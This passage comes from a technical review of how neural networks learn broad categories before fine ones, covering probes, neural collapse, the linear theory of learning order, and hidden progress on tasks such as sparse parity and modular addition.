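where P_r is the share of images in group r. A correct class always gives the correct group, and a wrong class falls into it by luck with probability 0.522² + 0.398² + 0.080², or about 0.44. Any accuracy above this formula means that the network's errors tend to stay within the WordNet groups. At the end of training, the accuracies were:

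| Network | 1,000 classes (%) | 3 random groups (%) | 3 WordNet superclasses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.0 | 87.6 | 97.7 |
| ResNet-18 | 69.8 | 83.0 | 96.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | 75.6 | 86.3 | 97.1 |
| MobileNet-V3 | 75.6 | 86.3 | 97.2 |

In all four networks, superclass accuracy approached its final value much sooner than accuracy on random groups. ResNet-50, which trained for 200 epochs, reached 95% of its final superclass accuracy in 6 epochs and 95% of its final accuracy on random groups in 64.

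The delay grew as the categories became narrower. Malashin and colleagues repeated the test on animal photographs alone, dividing the classes into 2 to 18 groups. The table shows how many epochs ResNet-50 needed to reach 95% of its final accuracy on some of these divisions.

| Number of animal groups | WordNet groups (epochs) | Random groups (epochs) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 46 |
| 4 | 13 | 105 |
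| 8 | 25 | 114 |
| 18 | 48 | 114 |

The effect was weaker on CIFAR-100, a dataset of very small photographs in 100 classes, grouped into official superclasses of only five classes each. It also appeared in a BERT model fine-tuned to sort texts into 14 classes. But BERT had already learned a great deal about words in earlier training, so that result is not about learning from scratch.

These experiments give good evidence that classifiers get broad categories right before narrow ones. They don't show that the hidden layers contain more than the outputs, because superclass accuracy is itself computed from the outputs. Suppose a network has learned only to recognise animals and gives every animal class the same probability. On photographs of animals, its top answer would have the right superclass every time but the right class only once in 398. The outputs would contain everything the network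 had learned, but the usual accuracy score would not reflect it because only the exact class counts as correct.

The published figures suggest that ResNet-50 was in a milder version of this state at epoch 6. Its superclass accuracy was about 93%, but its accuracy on random groups was below 95% of the final value, which by the formula puts its class accuracy at about 70% or less. At least three quarters of its wrong answers must therefore have been in the right superclass, compared with the 44% expected by chance. This may understate what the outputs contained, because the method uses only the top answer. Adding up the probabilities of all the animal classes could give the right superclass even when the most probable class does not.

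At epoch 6, superclass accuracy was near-final, but the superclass error was still about 7%, three times its final value of 2.3%. Malashin and colleagues found that, relative to their final values, superclass errors were higher than class errors during the first 10 to 20 epochs and about the same afterwards. ResNet-18's final superclass error was 1.6 times that of ResNet-50, while its class error was 1.4 times as high. Most photographs are easy to place in a superclass, but the difficult ones benefit from long training and a larger network.

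### Superclasses in the hidden layers

A probe-output gap for superclasses would require a probe that identifies superclasses better than the network's own output does. Malashin and colleagues fitted logistic regression probes to several layers, using ten images per class. They fitted each probe to the 1,000 classes and then scored it by superclass, which worked better than fitting it to the three superclasses directly.

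In ResNet-18, these probes reached 73.2% accuracy after the first block of layers, 79.6% after the second, 87.7% after the third and 95.5% after the last. Answering "artifact" every time would give 52.2%. The early layers therefore contain some information about superclasses, but far less than the last one. The same was true at other checkpoints and in ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, where no intermediate layer matched the top layer.

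This contradicts Alsallakh and colleagues, who found the early layers of AlexNet almost as good as its output at sorting images into broad groups. The architectures and measures differ. Alsallakh and colleagues coloured each group by its recall, the share of the group's images that the classifier assigned to it. A classifier can raise its recall on a large group by choosing that group too often. The newer probes cover three architectures and have reported accuracies, so they are the better guide to where superclasses become readable.

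The last-layer probe on ResNet-18 scored 95.5%, slightly below the 96.3% for the network's own answers. The probe had few training examples, so it may have missed something, but this comparison shows no sign of superclass information that the readout didn't use. A gap could still exist in the first epochs. Testing for it would require the same comparison at those checkpoints, with more examples per class and an untrained baseline.

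Malashin and colleagues also compared distances between classes in the representation with distances in WordNet. They first reduced each representation to ten dimensions with UMAP, a method designed to keep neighbouring points together. For each pair of classes, they measured how many images of one class lay within a given radius of at least one image of the other, and averaged this over a range of radii. Classes that overlapped more counted as closer.

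In the top layers of ResNet-50, the correlation between these distances and the number of WordNet links rose steeply in the first five epochs, peaked at about 0.6 in the middle of training, and then declined. The researchers connect the decline with neural collapse. Lower layers had lower correlations throughout. The early rise shows that training quickly arranges the classes in a way that resembles WordNet. But in their comparison of layers, the outputs were organised by category as much as the hidden layer was, with a correlation of 0.59 for the representation just before the readout and 0.60 for the scores after it.

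### Similar classes in the readout weights

The readout has one row per class, and comparing these rows can also show which classes the network treats as similar. In *Inspecting Training Dynamics of Similarity Development in Supervised Vision Networks*, Filus and Żarski (2026) computed the cosine between every pair of rows. They trained six networks for 400 epochs on Mini-ImageNet, a set of 100 ImageNet classes. Two were standard convolutional networks, two were vision transformers, and two combined ideas from both.

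After five epochs, ResNet-18's matrix already had two large blocks, one for animals and one for artifacts. The same structure was much weaker in SwinV2, a transformer. Across the networks, the match with WordNet improved most in roughly the first 25 epochs, while accuracy and loss improved most over the first 50 to 100. Filus and Żarski found the same pattern on CIFAR-100.

They measured the match as the cosine between the two similarity matrices, after rescaling each matrix's entries to run from 0 to 1. Even unrelated matrices can score highly on this measure, because none of their entries is negative. If the entries of two independent matrices were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected cosine would be about 0.75. The networks reached values between 0.8 and about 0.84, so a high score is weak evidence of a match by itself. The rise during training and the visible blocks are more informative.

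ResNet-18's confusion matrix took longer to develop a clear block structure than its weights did. At epoch 5 the matrix still showed many confusions between animals and artifacts, as well as vertical stripes, which appear when a network gives the same few answers to many different images. Another of the networks, MobileNetV2, also made errors both between and within broad categories at epoch 5, labelling a missile as a dalmatian and confusing a golden retriever with another breed. By epoch 50, it mostly confused similar classes, such as parallel bars and horizontal bars.

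This delay may arise because a confusion matrix records only the highest score for each image, and a few classes with generally high scores can dominate it. The full list of scores should already show the grouping in the weights. The scores are z = Wh, so if two rows of W point in nearly the same direction, their scores tend to rise and fall together from image to image. This explanation is simpler than supposing that the network has knowledge its outputs do not yet express. Correlating the scores of different classes at epoch 5 would test it directly.

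The most suggestive case is a network that failed to learn its task. Filus and Żarski retrained one of their vision transformers with a much higher learning rate, and its accuracy stayed very poor while its loss hardly fell. The match between its readout weights and WordNet jumped early, to a lower peak than in the successful network, then dropped and climbed slowly until the end. On average, its wrong answers ranked about as close in similarity to the right class as random answers would. So the weights were gaining some structure that accuracy barely reflected. However, this is only one network, described in an appendix that was not peer reviewed, and its small improvements also showed in the loss.

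### Selective neurons and leading components

Two studies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet looked at activations inside the network instead of its readout or its answers. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, measured how strongly each channel, a set of units that apply the same filter across the image, prefers one class. If μ_max is the channel's average activation on its favourite class and μ_rest its average on all the others, the selectivity is

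SI = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

plus a tiny constant in the denominator. It is 0 for a channel that responds equally to all classes and 1 for a channel that responds to only one.

Average selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch in every part of the network. It then fell over the next few epochs in the early and middle layers but stayed high in the last layers. The measurements began with random weights, so the rise must come from training.

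An early peak in selectivity for single classes doesn't necessarily contradict the idea that networks learn broad categories first, because the index can also be high for a channel that responds to a whole group of classes. A channel that responded equally to 100 kinds of dog and to none of the other 900 classes would score 0.82. The peak could therefore come from detectors for single classes, for broad groups or for both. Recomputing the index with superclasses in place of classes would help to tell these apart.

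Ranadive and colleagues also tested whether the peak matters. Silencing the most selective channels in the early and middle layers generally did more damage in the first epochs than later, although silencing random channels did even more throughout. They then trained networks with a strong penalty on selectivity in those layers. The penalty clearly lowered accuracy when applied from the start, but had almost no effect when it began after the first epoch. This suggests that early selectivity helps training. However, strongly encouraging selectivity in the first four epochs also harmed the network, so the penalty may have done some of its damage simply by disturbing the network heavily at that stage.

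In a conference abstract, *Learning dynamics reveal the natural basis of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2026) tracked a network's principal components over training. Principal components are perpendicular directions in activation space, ordered by how much the activations vary along them. Chen and Bonner took the components from the fully trained network and projected the activations from every epoch onto them. The leading components were almost fully developed after one epoch. Components with less variance developed gradually, and some did not settle until the last epochs. Individual neurons did not divide into early and late ones in this way.

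This result fits a coarse-to-fine order if the leading components separate broad categories, but the abstract doesn't report a test of this. A component with high variance might instead reflect a photograph's brightness or how much sky it shows, and even layers with random weights could pass on some of that variation. The abstract also gives no figures for how far each component had developed before training. The result supports the claim that large parts of the representation settle early, but it doesn't show what those parts represent.

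### Ten clusters from five labels

The clearest evidence that a network learns structure its answers don't show comes from changing the labels. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, into five pairs: aeroplanes with dogs, cars with frogs, birds with horses, cats with ships, and deer with lorries. They trained ResNet-18 on the five merged labels, so the network had no separate answers for "dog" and "aeroplane".

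*Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* reports the average squared distance between the last-layer representations of every two original classes at epochs 20, 120, 240 and 350. The images first formed ten clusters, one for each original class. The two classes in each pair later moved towards each other, as neural collapse would predict, but never merged completely. The structure of the images thus affected the representation before the structure of the labels did.

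Yang and colleagues tested how much of the original distinction remained at the end of training without using the original training labels. They projected the representations into two dimensions, split each merged class into two clusters, and fitted a linear probe to the cluster numbers. They then chose the matching between clusters and original class names that gave the highest score. The probe predicted the correct original class for more than 93% of test images, about the same accuracy as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. Guessing within each pair would give at most about 50%. The clusters were still visible after 1,000 epochs.

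The network's top answer cannot distinguish the two members of a pair, since they have the same label, but the other scores might partly do so. A photograph of a dog could raise the score for "cat or ship" by a different amount than a photograph of an aeroplane would. A probe on the five scores would show how much of this distinction remains in the outputs. Without that probe, the experiment shows that the representation contains more information than the top answer, but not how much more it contains than all five scores.

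The ten clusters also depend on the labels more than they appear to. To tell "aeroplane or dog" from "cat or ship", a network must distinguish dogs from cats and aeroplanes from ships. Features that distinguish dogs from aeroplanes are therefore useful for the task, even though the two share a label.

Grouping similar classes removes much of this pressure. Yang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on the 20 official superclasses of CIFAR-100 and found that the original classes within them separated much less than when they merged the same classes at random. Bicycles and motorcycles overlapped, but both were separate from buses, pickup trucks and trains. Crabs and lobsters also overlapped.

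They also did the reverse, splitting each CIFAR-10 class at random into two labels. Early in training, the representations again approached 10 clusters rather than 20, because nothing in a photograph indicates which half it belongs to. Some networks may not behave this way. With the five merged labels, Yang and colleagues saw the finer structure in ResNet and DenseNet but not in VGG, an older convolutional architecture. How strong the structure was also depended on the learning rate and the penalty on large weights.

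### Learned categories or similar-looking images

Animals often look alike and appear against similar backgrounds, so a network could group them by appearance without representing anything like the category "animal". Comparing it with an untrained network would show how much of the early grouping comes from training.

Malashin and colleagues report no such baseline for their superclass probes. The steep rise in the correlation with WordNet shows that training contributed to the arrangement of the classes, but not how much similarity was there from the start. Yang and colleagues don't report a baseline either, but their final result hardly needs one, because random weights would be unlikely to support 93% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

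The readout rows studied by Filus and Żarski start out random, with no relation to the classes, but this starting point may not be an adequate baseline because training changes each row according to the representations it receives. For an image with representation h, one step moves row w_k in proportion to (y_k − p_k)h, where y_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise, and p_k is the predicted probability. If random layers already give similar-looking classes similar representations, the readout will soon develop similar rows for them, even if the layers below learn nothing. A suitable control would train only the readout on top of frozen random layers and compute the same matrix.

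Even a successful comparison with an untrained network would not show what kind of similarity the network had learned. It might recognise superclasses from the coarse pattern of light and dark and need fine detail only for the classes. Malashin and colleagues tested this by blurring the images for ResNet-50 at epochs 10 and 195 and for ViT-B/16 at epochs 5 and 140. If the early networks relied more on coarse patterns, blurring should have harmed them less than the later ones, but the researchers found no such difference for superclasses or for classes. Blurring leaves colour and much of the background in place, so the test does not rule out those cues.

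Other results suggest that such cues matter. Alsallakh and colleagues found that the neurons that respond to a whole group often detect shape, pose or background. Background helped to identify fishes and geological formations. Filus and Żarski also found that, in networks trained to find objects in everyday scenes, the readout weights for fire hydrants and road signs resembled those for vehicles. These objects appear on streets with vehicles but don't share a close WordNet category with them.

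The early groups are therefore best described as sets of images that look alike or share a setting, and these sets often match WordNet categories. To distinguish the effect of setting from that of category, researchers could track superclass accuracy on test photographs of animals in streets and vehicles in fields. If accuracy rose as early on these images as on ordinary ones, background could not explain why networks learn broad categories first.

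## Why are broad distinctions learned first, and why can they fade?

A network learns to separate animals from vehicles before it learns to separate breeds of dog. Two photographs of dogs resemble each other more than either resembles a photograph of a lorry, but that alone doesn't explain why the broad distinction comes first, since the network could learn both at the same rate. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) explained the order in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* by solving the equations of training for a very simple network.

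### A network with two linear layers

The network learns facts about living things. Its input x has one entry per item, which is 1 for the current item and 0 for the others. The target y lists the item's properties, such as whether it can fly. The first layer computes the hidden representation h = W₁x, and the second computes the predicted properties ŷ = W₂h. Because there is no nonlinear step between them, the two layers can compute only what a single table of weights could, but they learn differently. Each training step changes W₁ and W₂ slightly to reduce the squared error ‖y − ŷ‖².

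If the steps are small, their combined effect depends on averages over the whole dataset. The most important is the input-output correlation matrix M = E[yxᵀ], which records how strongly each property goes with each item. Singular value decomposition splits M into modes:

M = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each v places the items along one dimension, for example with animals on the positive side and plants on the negative side. The matching u lists the properties that go with that dimension, and the singular value s measures how much of the dataset the pair accounts for.

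Saxe and colleagues assume that the inputs are uncorrelated and that the weights start small, so that the modes develop almost independently. Let c be the strength with which the first layer carries a mode, and d the strength with which the second layer does. Training changes them at the rates

τ dc/dt = d(s − cd) and τ dd/dt = c(s − cd),

where t counts passes through the data and τ is larger when the learning rate is smaller. Each layer's growth is proportional to the strength of the other, so a mode that is weak in both grows slowly at first. Growth stops when the product cd reaches s. Small random weights make c and d roughly equal at the start, and they then stay equal. The product a = cd is the strength of the mode from input to output, and it follows

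τ da/dt = 2a(s − a).

This is the equation for logistic growth. Starting from a₀, its solution is

a(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀).

A mode reaches half its final strength at t = (τ/2s) ln(s/a₀ − 1). Apart from the logarithm, this time is inversely proportional to s, so the network learns the strongest modes first.

### Canary, salmon, oak and rose

The smallest dataset that Saxe and colleagues use has four items: a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. To get round numbers, suppose we enlarge it slightly so that all four items share six properties, the two animals share three more, the two plants share three others, and each item has two properties of its own. The singular values are then in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1, and in suitable units they are 4, 2 and 1. With a₀ = 0.01, the modes develop as follows.

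| Mode | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose | s | Half strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common to all four | + | + | + | + | 4 | 0.75τ |
| Animal or plant | + | + | − | − | 2 | 1.32τ |
| Canary or salmon | + | − | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.30τ |
| Oak or rose | 0 | 0 | + | − | 1 | 2.30τ |

The animal-plant mode is stronger than the canary-salmon mode because it involves all four items and more shared properties. When the animal-plant mode reaches half its full strength, at 1.32τ, the two finest modes have reached only 12% of theirs.

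In between, the network treats a salmon largely as a typical animal. Since one of the two animals can fly, its prediction that a salmon can fly rises to about a third of the value for a true property, at around 1.65τ, and then falls back to zero. Saxe and colleagues found the same rise and fall in their own dataset and compared it with young children's belief that worms have bones. The total error never increases during this time, because learning what animals have in common improves many predictions and worsens only a few.

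### What determines the order

The order depends on having two layers. In a network with a single layer of weights, a mode grows at a rate proportional to s − a, without the extra factor of a. Every mode would then reach half strength at the same time, about 0.69τ.

Saxe and colleagues also derived the learning order for larger hierarchies. In their model, each property starts at the root of a family tree and has a small chance of switching between present and absent along every branch. Items with a recent common ancestor therefore share more properties. They proved that the singular values fall from the broadest distinctions to the finest, and that the time needed to learn each level grows roughly with the square root of its number of branches. If every branch divides into four, each level takes about twice as long as the one above it.

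Networks learn strong distinctions before weak ones, and in most hierarchies the broad distinctions are the strongest. But if the canary had less in common with the salmon than with the oak, the canary-salmon mode would have the larger singular value and develop first. Saxe and colleagues constructed hierarchies of this kind, in which middle-level categories such as "bird" have an advantage over "animal". Frequency also affects the order of learning. *The implicit geometry of language*, a thesis from the University of British Columbia, reports that networks trained on text separated parts of speech early, and that networks trained on an unbalanced set of handwritten digits separated the majority classes early. Giving rare classes more weight in the loss made the singular values more equal and sped up the learning of those classes.

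In the model, the hierarchy is in the targets, and the inputs are all equally different from each other. An image classifier's labels are instead one-hot, meaning that the target is 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other, so any similarity between classes must come from the images. If the inputs were also uncorrelated, all the singular values would be equal and the model would predict no order of learning.

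Saxe and colleagues do not treat similar inputs with one-hot labels, but their equations can be extended to a simple version. Suppose each class has one typical image, and these images resemble each other in the same tree-like way as the properties did. Let m be the strength of a mode in the images and p the mode's strength in the outputs, as a share of its final value. Then

τ dp/dt = 2mp(1 − p).

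Broad distinctions still grow fastest because they have the largest m. The order of learning now depends entirely on how the images look, which fits the evidence that a classifier's early groups contain similar-looking images.

### How far ahead the hidden layer can get

Since c and d are equal, each is √a. A mode therefore has strength √a in the hidden layer and a in the outputs. At 1.32τ, the canary-salmon mode has a strength of 0.35 in the hidden layer and 0.12 in the outputs. Saxe and colleagues point out a related effect in trained networks, where the matrix of similarities between outputs is the square of the matrix of similarities between hidden representations. Strong distinctions stand out more in the outputs than in the hidden layer, and weak ones stand out less.

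They do not discuss probes, but their solution can be used to estimate how far the outputs lag behind the hidden layer. The hidden layer reaches half its final strength when a = s/4, which happens ((ln 3)/2)(τ/s), or about 0.55τ/s, before the outputs reach half of theirs. For the canary-salmon mode, the hidden layer reaches this point at 1.75τ and the outputs at 2.30τ. The lag does not grow if learning takes longer to begin. Starting from a₀ = 0.000001 would delay the outputs' half-strength point to 6.9τ, but the hidden layer would still be only 0.55τ ahead.

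A probe has a further advantage because its weights are fitted separately from the network's. If the canary and the salmon differ slightly along one direction of h, the probe can multiply that difference by a large weight. It can then detect a mode that is still too weak to determine the network's answer, for example when a test counts "can fly" as the answer only if the prediction exceeds a fixed threshold.

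But the probe's advantage comes mostly from the threshold. The outputs also contain the mode, and a second probe fitted to them could enlarge it too. If the network only has to rank flying above swimming for a canary, it is right as soon as the mode outweighs the random variation from the initial weights. The probe's early success also wouldn't show that the network had learned the distinction, because a probe would succeed on an untrained network too. A wide enough random first layer already gives the four items different representations.

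The model therefore explains the order of learning well but explains a long delay in the outputs poorly. When the layers are balanced, a mode can't be strong in the representation and absent from the readout, which rules out a gap as wide as the one between probe and verb choice in Pythia-6.9B. The equations also allow unbalanced layers. If s = 1 and the first layer already carries the mode at full strength (c = 1) while the second doesn't carry it (d = 0), the outputs reach half strength after about 0.6τ, much sooner than the 2.30τ they need when both layers start from small weights. A much longer delay in the readout would need a cause that the model leaves out.

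Saxe and colleagues say their solution applies to slow learning from small initial weights, not to networks that begin with substantial knowledge. Their model uses squared error, whereas most classifiers and language models train on cross-entropy. Each item has its own input unit, so the model can't be used to test generalisation to new examples of an item, such as a new photograph of a canary. Because the network is linear, it also can't learn a rule such as "exactly one of these two features is present". Part of the case for applying the theory more widely is an older simulation that Saxe and colleagues reproduce. In it, a nonlinear network separated animals from plants, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally the individual items.

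The linear model also doesn't explain why a broad distinction would fade. Once a mode has grown, a(t) stays near s, so the animal-plant mode remains stronger than the canary-salmon mode indefinitely.

### Neural collapse

The decline in ResNet-50's match with WordNet suggests that the broad structure does weaken in real classifiers. The usual explanation is neural collapse, first described in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (Papyan, Han and Donoho, 2020).

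Researchers often keep training a classifier after it labels every training image correctly, because the cross-entropy loss is still above zero. Papyan and colleagues call this period the terminal phase. They trained 480 networks and selected the best for each combination of three convolutional architectures and seven image datasets, including ImageNet. Each dataset had the same or nearly the same number of images in every class. During the terminal phase, the representations of each class shrank towards their mean, and the readout's rows came to point in the same directions as the class means. The network's answers increasingly matched those of the nearest-mean rule.

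The means also moved into a symmetrical arrangement. Measured from their common centre, they approached equal lengths, and with C classes the cosine between any two approached

−1/(C − 1),

the lowest value that all pairs can have at once. Four classes would lie at the corners of a regular tetrahedron, whose counterpart for any number of classes is called a regular simplex. With 1,000 classes the cosine is about −0.001, so any two means are almost perpendicular. A beagle is then as far from a terrier as from a lorry, and a matrix of similarities between classes has the same value in every entry off the diagonal. Nothing remains in it to correlate with WordNet.

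The symmetry comes from the labels. A one-hot label for "beagle" treats "terrier" and "lorry" as equally wrong. Theorists often study a simplified problem, the unconstrained features model, in which training can place each representation anywhere, regardless of the image. Swapping the names of two classes doesn't change this problem, so there is no reason for one pair of classes to be closer together than another. *Heads collapse, features stay* (2025) cites proofs that the collapsed arrangement is optimal for standard supervised objectives.

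These proofs concern the training examples at the end of a long training process, which real networks may not reach. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) found that collapse did not appear on test images for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* found, using merged labels, that even on training images the small variation remaining within a class can preserve distinctions that the labels leave out.

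After collapse, a probe can still separate broad categories, but it can separate random groups of classes equally well. A study that tracks only the probe's accuracy on "animal" would miss that natural groups have lost their advantage over random ones.

### The puzzle for language models

The theory is harder to accept for language models, because their representations clearly reflect similarities of meaning. One explanation is that similar contexts share possible continuations. "San Francisco is famous for its" may be followed by "beaches" in one document and "restaurants" in another, and some of the same words follow other cities' names. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025) connects the concepts in a model's representations to the singular value decomposition of statistics on which words follow which contexts.

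But a long passage of text nearly always occurs only once in the training data, followed by one word, so its label is effectively one-hot. In the preprint *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) asked how a network could learn similarities between contexts from such labels if the labels eventually favour a collapsed arrangement.

They built small artificial languages in which they knew the similarities exactly. The simplest has two colours and four shapes, which combine into eight labels. Each of its 800 examples consists of a unique ID number, a shade of colour and a variety of shape. Given "768 dark-red small-circle", for instance, the network must predict the label "red-circle". The network never receives the words "red" or "circle" separately, and the target "red-circle" is no closer to "red-square" than to "blue-star".

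They trained transformers with one to eight layers and widths of 4 to 64 for 10,000 passes through the data. At each checkpoint, they computed the matrix of inner products between the last-layer representations of all pairs of examples, then correlated it with two reference matrices. The semantic reference gives the number of attributes that two examples share (0, 1 or 2), and the label reference is 1 if they have the same label and 0 otherwise.

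The match with the semantic reference rose early, came close to 1 in some models and then declined, while the match with the label reference rose throughout. In the largest model, the inner products at epoch 30 clearly reflected the number of shared attributes. By the end, they had moved towards reflecting only whether the labels were the same or different. Wider models showed both the early grouping by attributes and the later shift towards labels more fully, so the early grouping can't be due to models being too narrow to separate the labels.

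The two references overlap because examples with the same label also share both attributes. With eight equally common labels, the correlation between the references is 5/7, or about 0.71, so a completely collapsed network would still score 0.71 on the semantic reference. Zhao and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only pairs with different labels. Pairs that shared an attribute again became more similar than pairs that shared none, and the difference later shrank. This check is the paper's best evidence that similarity between labels rises and then falls.

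The same rise and decline appeared in two more complicated languages. In one, the classes of the subject and verb together determined the object, giving 100 labels of unequal frequency. In the other, the deciding word depended on the sentence's tree structure, which brackets marked in the input. In this second language, the semantic match peaked later, and traces of it remained after 10,000 epochs, especially in narrow models. Earlier layers could keep some of the semantic structure after the last layer had become more label-like.

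### Why the similarity comes and goes

To explain the early phase, Zhao and colleagues reduced the transformer to a model that adds up a vector for each input token, rescales the sum to length 1 and applies a readout. They analysed a version in which every red example contains the same "red" token and every circle the same "circle" token. Updating the vector for "red" therefore moves all the red examples at once, whatever their labels.

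Their first theorem describes a single training step from a nearly uninformative start, with the readout fixed in its collapsed arrangement. Let B be the table of which attributes belong to which label, and let there be n examples per label. The representations of the labels then move approximately in proportion to

I + nBᵀB,

after subtracting their average. Each entry of BᵀB counts the attributes that two labels share. The identity matrix I comes from the identification numbers, which each affect only one example.

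The sizes of these movements can be calculated from B. In one simulation, which used five examples per label, the step has a relative strength of 21 along the red-blue distinction, 11 along the distinctions among shapes, and 1 along the remaining directions, which separate particular combinations of colour and shape. The linear theory's rule applies here too, except that the similarity is now in the inputs. The red-blue distinction is strongest because each colour covers four labels and each shape only two.

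The second theorem shows that if the loss reaches its minimum, the representations form the regular simplex, in which all these directions have equal strength. The colour and shape distinctions fade only relative to the others, which reach the same strength. This result depends on the rescaling to length 1, since the same model without it keeps its semantic structure to the end. In simulations, the early phase appeared even when the readout was frozen in its collapsed arrangement, so changes in the representation are enough to produce it.

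Linear probes should be able to detect the finer distinctions catching up. Early on, the representation of a red circle is roughly a vector for "red" plus a vector for "circle". One probe can then separate red from blue, but a second can't separate red circles, red squares, blue triangles and blue stars from the other four labels. After collapse, both probes would succeed. Comparing them at successive checkpoints would show when the change happened, without a reference matrix.

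A network can answer every example correctly even in the early phase. Suppose its readout gives each label one point for a matching colour and one for a matching shape. For a red circle, "red-circle" scores 2 and every other label scores at most 1, so the answer is always correct. But labels that share an attribute with the correct one still receive more probability than the rest, and training can lower the loss further by separating them from the correct label. This kind of semantic structure is therefore not a sign of a probe-output gap, and all of its decline can come after accuracy reaches 100%.

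It is unclear how much of this applies to large language models. The experiments trained networks on small datasets for thousands of passes, whereas language models usually see most of their text only once or a few times and do not reach zero loss on it. Their vocabularies are also usually much larger than the dimension of their representations, so a simplex with one corner per token can't fit in that space. Zhao and colleagues also note that the first few words of a document recur with different continuations, and these short contexts might help a model learn similarities that it later applies to long ones.

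## How can features improve while accuracy and loss stand still?

When a threshold keeps accuracy flat, the loss usually still falls. On some tasks, the loss also stays flat while the network makes progress, because learning part of the rule doesn't improve any prediction. The loss can also stay flat when a network already answers its training examples correctly, or when its outputs are too small to affect the error much.

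### Two of three bits

In a task called sparse parity, the input is a string of n random bits, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of k of them. The network must learn which k bits matter. When n is 50 and k is 3, there are 19,600 possible sets.

Suppose the label is x₁x₂x₃, and a network has found x₁ and x₂ but ignores x₃. Whatever the other bits are, x₃ is equally likely to be +1 or −1, and so is the label. A rule that ignores x₃ therefore can't be right more than 50% of the time or have an average cross-entropy below log 2, the loss from giving each answer a probability of one half. Finding two of the three bits doesn't let the network beat chance on either accuracy or loss.

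*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) trained many kinds of network on this task. Most of them stayed at chance accuracy for a long time, then improved suddenly. None of a million runs succeeded almost at once, as some would have if the networks were searching at random for the right bits. The time to success also depended mainly on the initial weights and much less on which examples the network saw.

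The gradient can point to the relevant bits long before the outputs reflect them. For example, suppose a single neuron receives five bits, each ±1, and outputs their sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The label is x₁x₂, and the loss is −yŷ, which is lower when the output ŷ agrees with the label y. One step of gradient descent, averaged over all 32 inputs, raises the weights on x₁ and x₂ by 3/16 of the learning rate and lowers the other three by 1/16.

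The difference comes from multiplying the label by the bit whose weight is being updated. For x₁ the product is x₂, since x₁² = 1, and for x₃ it is x₁x₂x₃. Whether the neuron is active correlates more strongly with a single bit than with a product of three. In general, the update to a relevant weight depends on a product of k − 1 bits, and the update to an irrelevant one depends on a product of k + 1. Barak and colleagues call the difference in correlation a Fourier gap. The gap shrinks as n grows, so noise in a small batch of examples can hide it, but its effect accumulates over many steps.

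Their progress measure is the largest change in any single weight since the start of training:

ρ_t = max_i |w_{t,i} − w_{0,i}|.

It rose gradually while loss and accuracy were flat, and it behaved differently in networks trained on noise.

Barak and colleagues also proved that, in a simplified network, the plateau can take up nearly all of the training time. This network divides the bits into k equal groups, each with one relevant bit, then computes a weighted sum for each group and multiplies the k sums together. With the loss −yŷ and exact gradients, only the weights on the relevant bits change. If these weights start equal, each weight a grows at the rate da/dt = a^(k−1). For k = 3 and a starting weight of 1, the solution is a = 1/(1 − t).

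Suppose each group has 10,001 bits, all with a starting weight of 1. The 10,000 irrelevant bits then add noise with a standard deviation of 100 to each sum, which gives these accuracies:

| Time t | Relevant weights | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50.00 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 50.00 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 50.03 |
| 0.97 | 33 | 50.9 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 66 |
| 0.997 | 333 | 99.9 |

The relevant weights grow tenfold before accuracy changes by a tenth of a percentage point. By then, each of the three sums is slightly informative. But the answer depends on their product, and multiplying three weak correlations gives an extremely weak one.

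This is good evidence of hidden progress in the weights, but it doesn't show that a probe could have decoded the parity. Successfully probing for x₁, x₂ or x₃ separately wouldn't show that the network had learned anything, because the same probe would also succeed on the raw input.

### Waves in modular addition

Learning also separates from accuracy in grokking, where a network fits its training examples long before it can answer new ones. The standard task is modular addition, in which the network receives two numbers a and b and must give the remainder when a + b is divided by a prime p. Any function of this remainder is a constant plus a weighted sum of the waves cos(2πk(a + b)/p) and sin(2πk(a + b)/p), where the whole number k is the frequency.

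*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) used these waves to follow a network's progress. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (Kumar and Sankaranarayanan, 2026) describes the method as computing two losses, one with only the network's key frequencies and one with those frequencies removed. If the network is developing the general rule, the first loss should fall, and the second should rise on the training examples because the network relies less on memorised answers. These measures showed a solution forming while the ordinary training loss was nearly flat.

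Researchers can only use these measures if they know what the solution looks like, which usually means analysing the fully trained network first. The measures are therefore better suited to explaining a jump afterwards than to predicting one in a task nobody has analysed.

### Quiet features

In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on ten tasks, including binary addition and multiplication, several graph problems and finding the stretch of a list with the largest sum. They then searched the activations for the steps of a known algorithm. In six of the tasks, the best validation loss stayed flat or fell slowly as the researchers increased the computing budget, and then dropped sharply. Similar drops occurred within single training runs. No training example appeared more than once, so the delay before the drop could not come from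 memorising examples first.

Binary addition shows why the loss can stay flat. Each bit of the sum is the parity of three bits: the two input bits at that position and the carry from the previous one. It is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. A network that computes the carry but can't yet combine it with both input bits is still at chance on the sum.

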